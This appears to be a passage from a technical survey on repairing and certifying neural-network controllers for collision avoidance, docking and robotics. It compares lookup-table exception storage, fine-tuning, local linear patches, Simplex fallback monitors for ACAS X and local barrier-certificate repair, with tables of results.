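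The third experiment concerns a spacecraft that must slow down as it approaches a dock. ReachECO took between 15 and 65 minutes to certify three controllers until docking, which takes more than 850 decisions. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition had certified all of a smaller starting region. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes to five cells. The third broke the speed limit in 24 per cent of test runs from the starting region and needed changes to 3,309 cells. These are less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total, but the circuit that stores the changes is almost as large as the controller.

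None of these systems has more than four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have five inputs each and respond to the exact state, so their state inputs would first need to be rounded, as in Bak and Tran's work. No repair can help an encounter that starts in the losing set.

### Fine-tuning and local patches

Fine-tuning continues training a finished network, here on examples of the failures. The table compares it with ReachECO on the cruise-control task with gaps up to 100 metres. Actions run from −1 to 1. The methods in the first four rows used the exact losing set, and those in the last two did not. NCubeV is the verifier that Teuber and colleagues built for VerSAILLE, and STLGym rewards a controller for keeping its smallest gap large.

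| Method | Type of controller | Result | Time | States with a new action | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Lookup tables | Proved | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning with BBReach | Lookup tables | Proved | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning with NCubeV | ReLU network | Proved | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE with NCubeV | ReLU network | Unproved | 88 s, repair only | 1.2% | 0.003 |
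| ReachECO, braking only | Lookup tables | Proved | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | ReLU network | Violated | 47 s, repair only | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Kresse and colleagues conclude that ReachECO changes a controller's behaviour less than fine-tuning does. It changes far fewer states, but its mean change is the same as with NCubeV fine-tuning. Before repair, the ReLU network also collided in fewer test runs (13 per cent) than the lookup-table controllers did on average (25 per cent), so it probably needed less repair.

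The smallest changes came from REASSURE, which Fu and Li (2021) introduced in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. Like Mosaic, it works on regions where a ReLU network is a single linear function. In one of their examples, x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

y = max(0, x1 + 2x2 − 1) + max(0, 2x1 − x2).

The output must lie between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Both terms are positive there, and in the whole region where this is so, y = 3x1 + x2 − 1. REASSURE uses linear programming to find the smallest linear correction that works throughout the region. One solution is 0.25 − 1.25x1, which changes the output to 1.75x1 + x2 − 0.75 and keeps it between 0 and 2. (The correction printed in the paper, −0.5x1 − 0.5x2, respects the upper limit but gives −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4).)

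A small extra network outputs 1 inside the region, and its output falls quickly to 0 outside, so the correction fades without a jump and is almost inactive elsewhere. Fu and Li prove that the repair also fixes undiscovered violations in the region and does not make a correct neighbouring region incorrect.

This guarantee concerns an input–output property, so someone has to work out beforehand which outputs make the closed loop safe. In the cruise-control comparison, the known losing set supplied that information. The patches added 2,350 parameters, and NCubeV could not process the patched network, so its safety remained unproved. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that REASSURE kept its guarantee but made the network perform much worse inside the repaired regions, and that REASSURE could not handle if-then rules.

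### Storing the exceptions in a table

If the correct output is known for every input on a grid, engineers can store the correct outputs for the inputs the network gets wrong instead of repairing it. Safety Nets store these in a small table of entries from the original lookup table. The system looks up each input in the small table and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for ACAS Xu. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 study divided the states into 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and vertical separation already lost. DeepPoly checked each box first, and slower verifiers handled the boxes it could not decide. The networks agreed with the table in about 95 to 96 per cent of cases and took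 up at least 122 MB, while the exceptions took up at most 162 kB.

Christensen and colleagues use a simpler check. They run each network at every grid point and store as an exception every point where its advisory differs from the table's. Agreement at the grid points is then 100 per cent by construction, and a better network only reduces the number of stored exceptions.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
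|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct without the exceptions | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

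Both systems fit into the 512 MB of a current flight management computer, but VerticalCAS exceeds the 120 MB limit that the original networks' developers had in mind. It stores the exceptions inefficiently, and they take up most of its memory. Packing each one into 17 bytes instead of about 280 would reduce the total to an estimated 20 MiB. A system covering the full range of speeds and altitudes would need much more memory.

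The networks reach this accuracy partly because they learn only which advisory is best, not the scores of all the advisories. A system that stores only the best advisory has no scores to average or to adjust with online costs, such as the one that Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for delayed pilots depended on, and the memory figures don't reflect this limitation.

Agreeing with the table is also a different goal from avoiding collisions. ACAS X is optimised first to prevent near mid-air collisions, but also to avoid disturbing the pilot. Jeannin and colleagues found table entries whose advisory can lead to a collision that another advisory would prevent. If a network gave the safer advisory there, the Safety Net would treat it as an error and restore the table's advisory.

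The same mechanism could support a safety proof more directly if the exception table held corrections from a closed-loop analysis instead of the original entries. BBReach and ReachECO can analyze this kind of controller, because it rounds every state to the nearest grid point and so issues one advisory per cell.

### Taking over at the last safe moment

A verified fallback controller leaves the main controller unchanged and intervenes only when necessary. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several uses of it in self-driving cars. It suits controllers that nobody can verify directly, because the proof covers only the monitor, the fallback and the moment of switching.

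Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) built such a system for ACAS X in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, using formulas like those for the safe regions. It has seven escape plans, each made up of one or two vertical advisories, such as a descent at 1,500 feet per minute followed by one at 2,500. Once per second, the monitor checks whether at least one plan would still work whichever advisory the aircraft follows for the next second, even if the pilot then takes several seconds to respond. If so, the monitor does nothing. Otherwise the state is critical, and the monitor intervenes unless the advisory from ACAS X already belongs to a safe plan.

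A simplified case shows when this happens. Two aircraft fly level at the same height, the only plan is a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding with an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared. If the advisory comes t seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the height gained by then is

25(t − 5) − 39 feet.

With 12 seconds left, the monitor can wait, because an advisory at 11 seconds would still gain 111 feet. At 11 seconds it has to act, because an advisory at 10 seconds would gain only 86 feet, less than the required 100. The actual monitor also allows for the pilot climbing or descending before responding, so it would have to step in earlier in this situation.

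Kouskoulas and colleagues tested the system on encounters that pass through critical states where ACAS X's advisory allows a collision. When the sensors met the proofs' assumptions, the fallback prevented every near mid-air collision. They then added sensor noise that the monitor was not configured for. ACAS X alone had a near mid-air collision in about 90 per cent of these encounters, compared with about 45 per cent when the fallback supplied penalties for unsafe advisories. The rate was lower still when the fallback ran without ACAS X.

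The noise came from the tracking software in that version of ACAS X. In one encounter, it made the horizontal distance appear to grow from 50 to 800 feet while the true distance fell from 600 to 500. The developers later improved the tracking. Waiting until the last safe moment keeps interventions rare but leaves little room for such errors. Once no plan can guarantee 100 feet of separation, the fallback selects the plan that guarantees the most, which may not be enough.

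In 500,000 simulated encounters typical of US airspace, adding the fallback lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by 3.6 per cent, from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000. Kouskoulas and colleagues explain that these encounters contain too few of the critical states for the fallback to make much difference.

An intervention can also prevent a vehicle from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that most such monitors check only immediate safety, and adds a check that the car can still reach its checkpoints after an intervention.

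### New obstacles after deployment

A certificate proves safety only for the obstacles known when its developers computed it. If a rockfall blocks part of a mine, a robot working there needs a new proof. Lv, Wang and colleagues change the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle (*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, 2026).

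Their certificate is a function B that is at most zero at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones. At every step it must satisfy

B(next state) ≤ λ B(current state), with λ between 0 and 1,

so B can never rise from zero or below to a positive value. Inside the box, a new function replaces B. The repair proceeds in stages:

1. Keep the controller and change only the last layer of the certificate network. The conditions are then linear in the unknown weights, and a linear program can solve them on a grid of points. A safety margin, based on how fast the functions can change, extends the result to the states between those points.
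2. If that fails, adjust the controller inside the box as well.
3. If that also fails, retrain the controller and certificate, but only inside the box.

Finally, a reachability analysis finds the states where the system can enter or leave the box, and a check determines whether the old and new functions fit together there. If the check succeeds, the system avoids all old and new obstacles at every time step in the model. The proof does not cover the time between steps.

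The tests added five new obstacles to each of four systems: two small mathematical systems (B1 and B2), the mountain car and the pendulum. All the local repairs succeeded. The repair for the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 15 minutes, and most later repairs took 11 to 85 seconds because they could reuse the previous one. Full retraining exceeded the two-hour limit on the pendulum's first obstacle. On the other three systems, it took 19 to 25 minutes for the first obstacle and exceeded the limit on the second. Where both methods succeeded, local repair was 17 times as fast on average, though only 3.5 times as fast on the mountain car. After five obstacles, the average reward had fallen by 16 per cent.

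The size of the box affects whether the repair works. When Lv and colleagues reduced the margin around the obstacle to 60 per cent of its normal width, the repair failed on both systems for which they report details. A likely reason is that the system entered the box too late for any change inside it to prevent a collision. At 140 per cent, the repair needed local retraining, which took 7 minutes for the mountain car and 14 for the pendulum.

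Shielding, which also protected the RoboRacer, needs no such preparation but adds computation to every run. On B1 with three new obstacles, it took 573 seconds of computation over 200 runs and succeeded in 97 per cent of them. Local repair took 96 seconds once and succeeded in all 200. At those rates, shielding uses less computation than repair if the obstacle disappears within about 33 runs. A vehicle that meets a new obstacle at speed cannot wait a minute for a certificate, so it has to stop or rely on a shield until the repair is finished.
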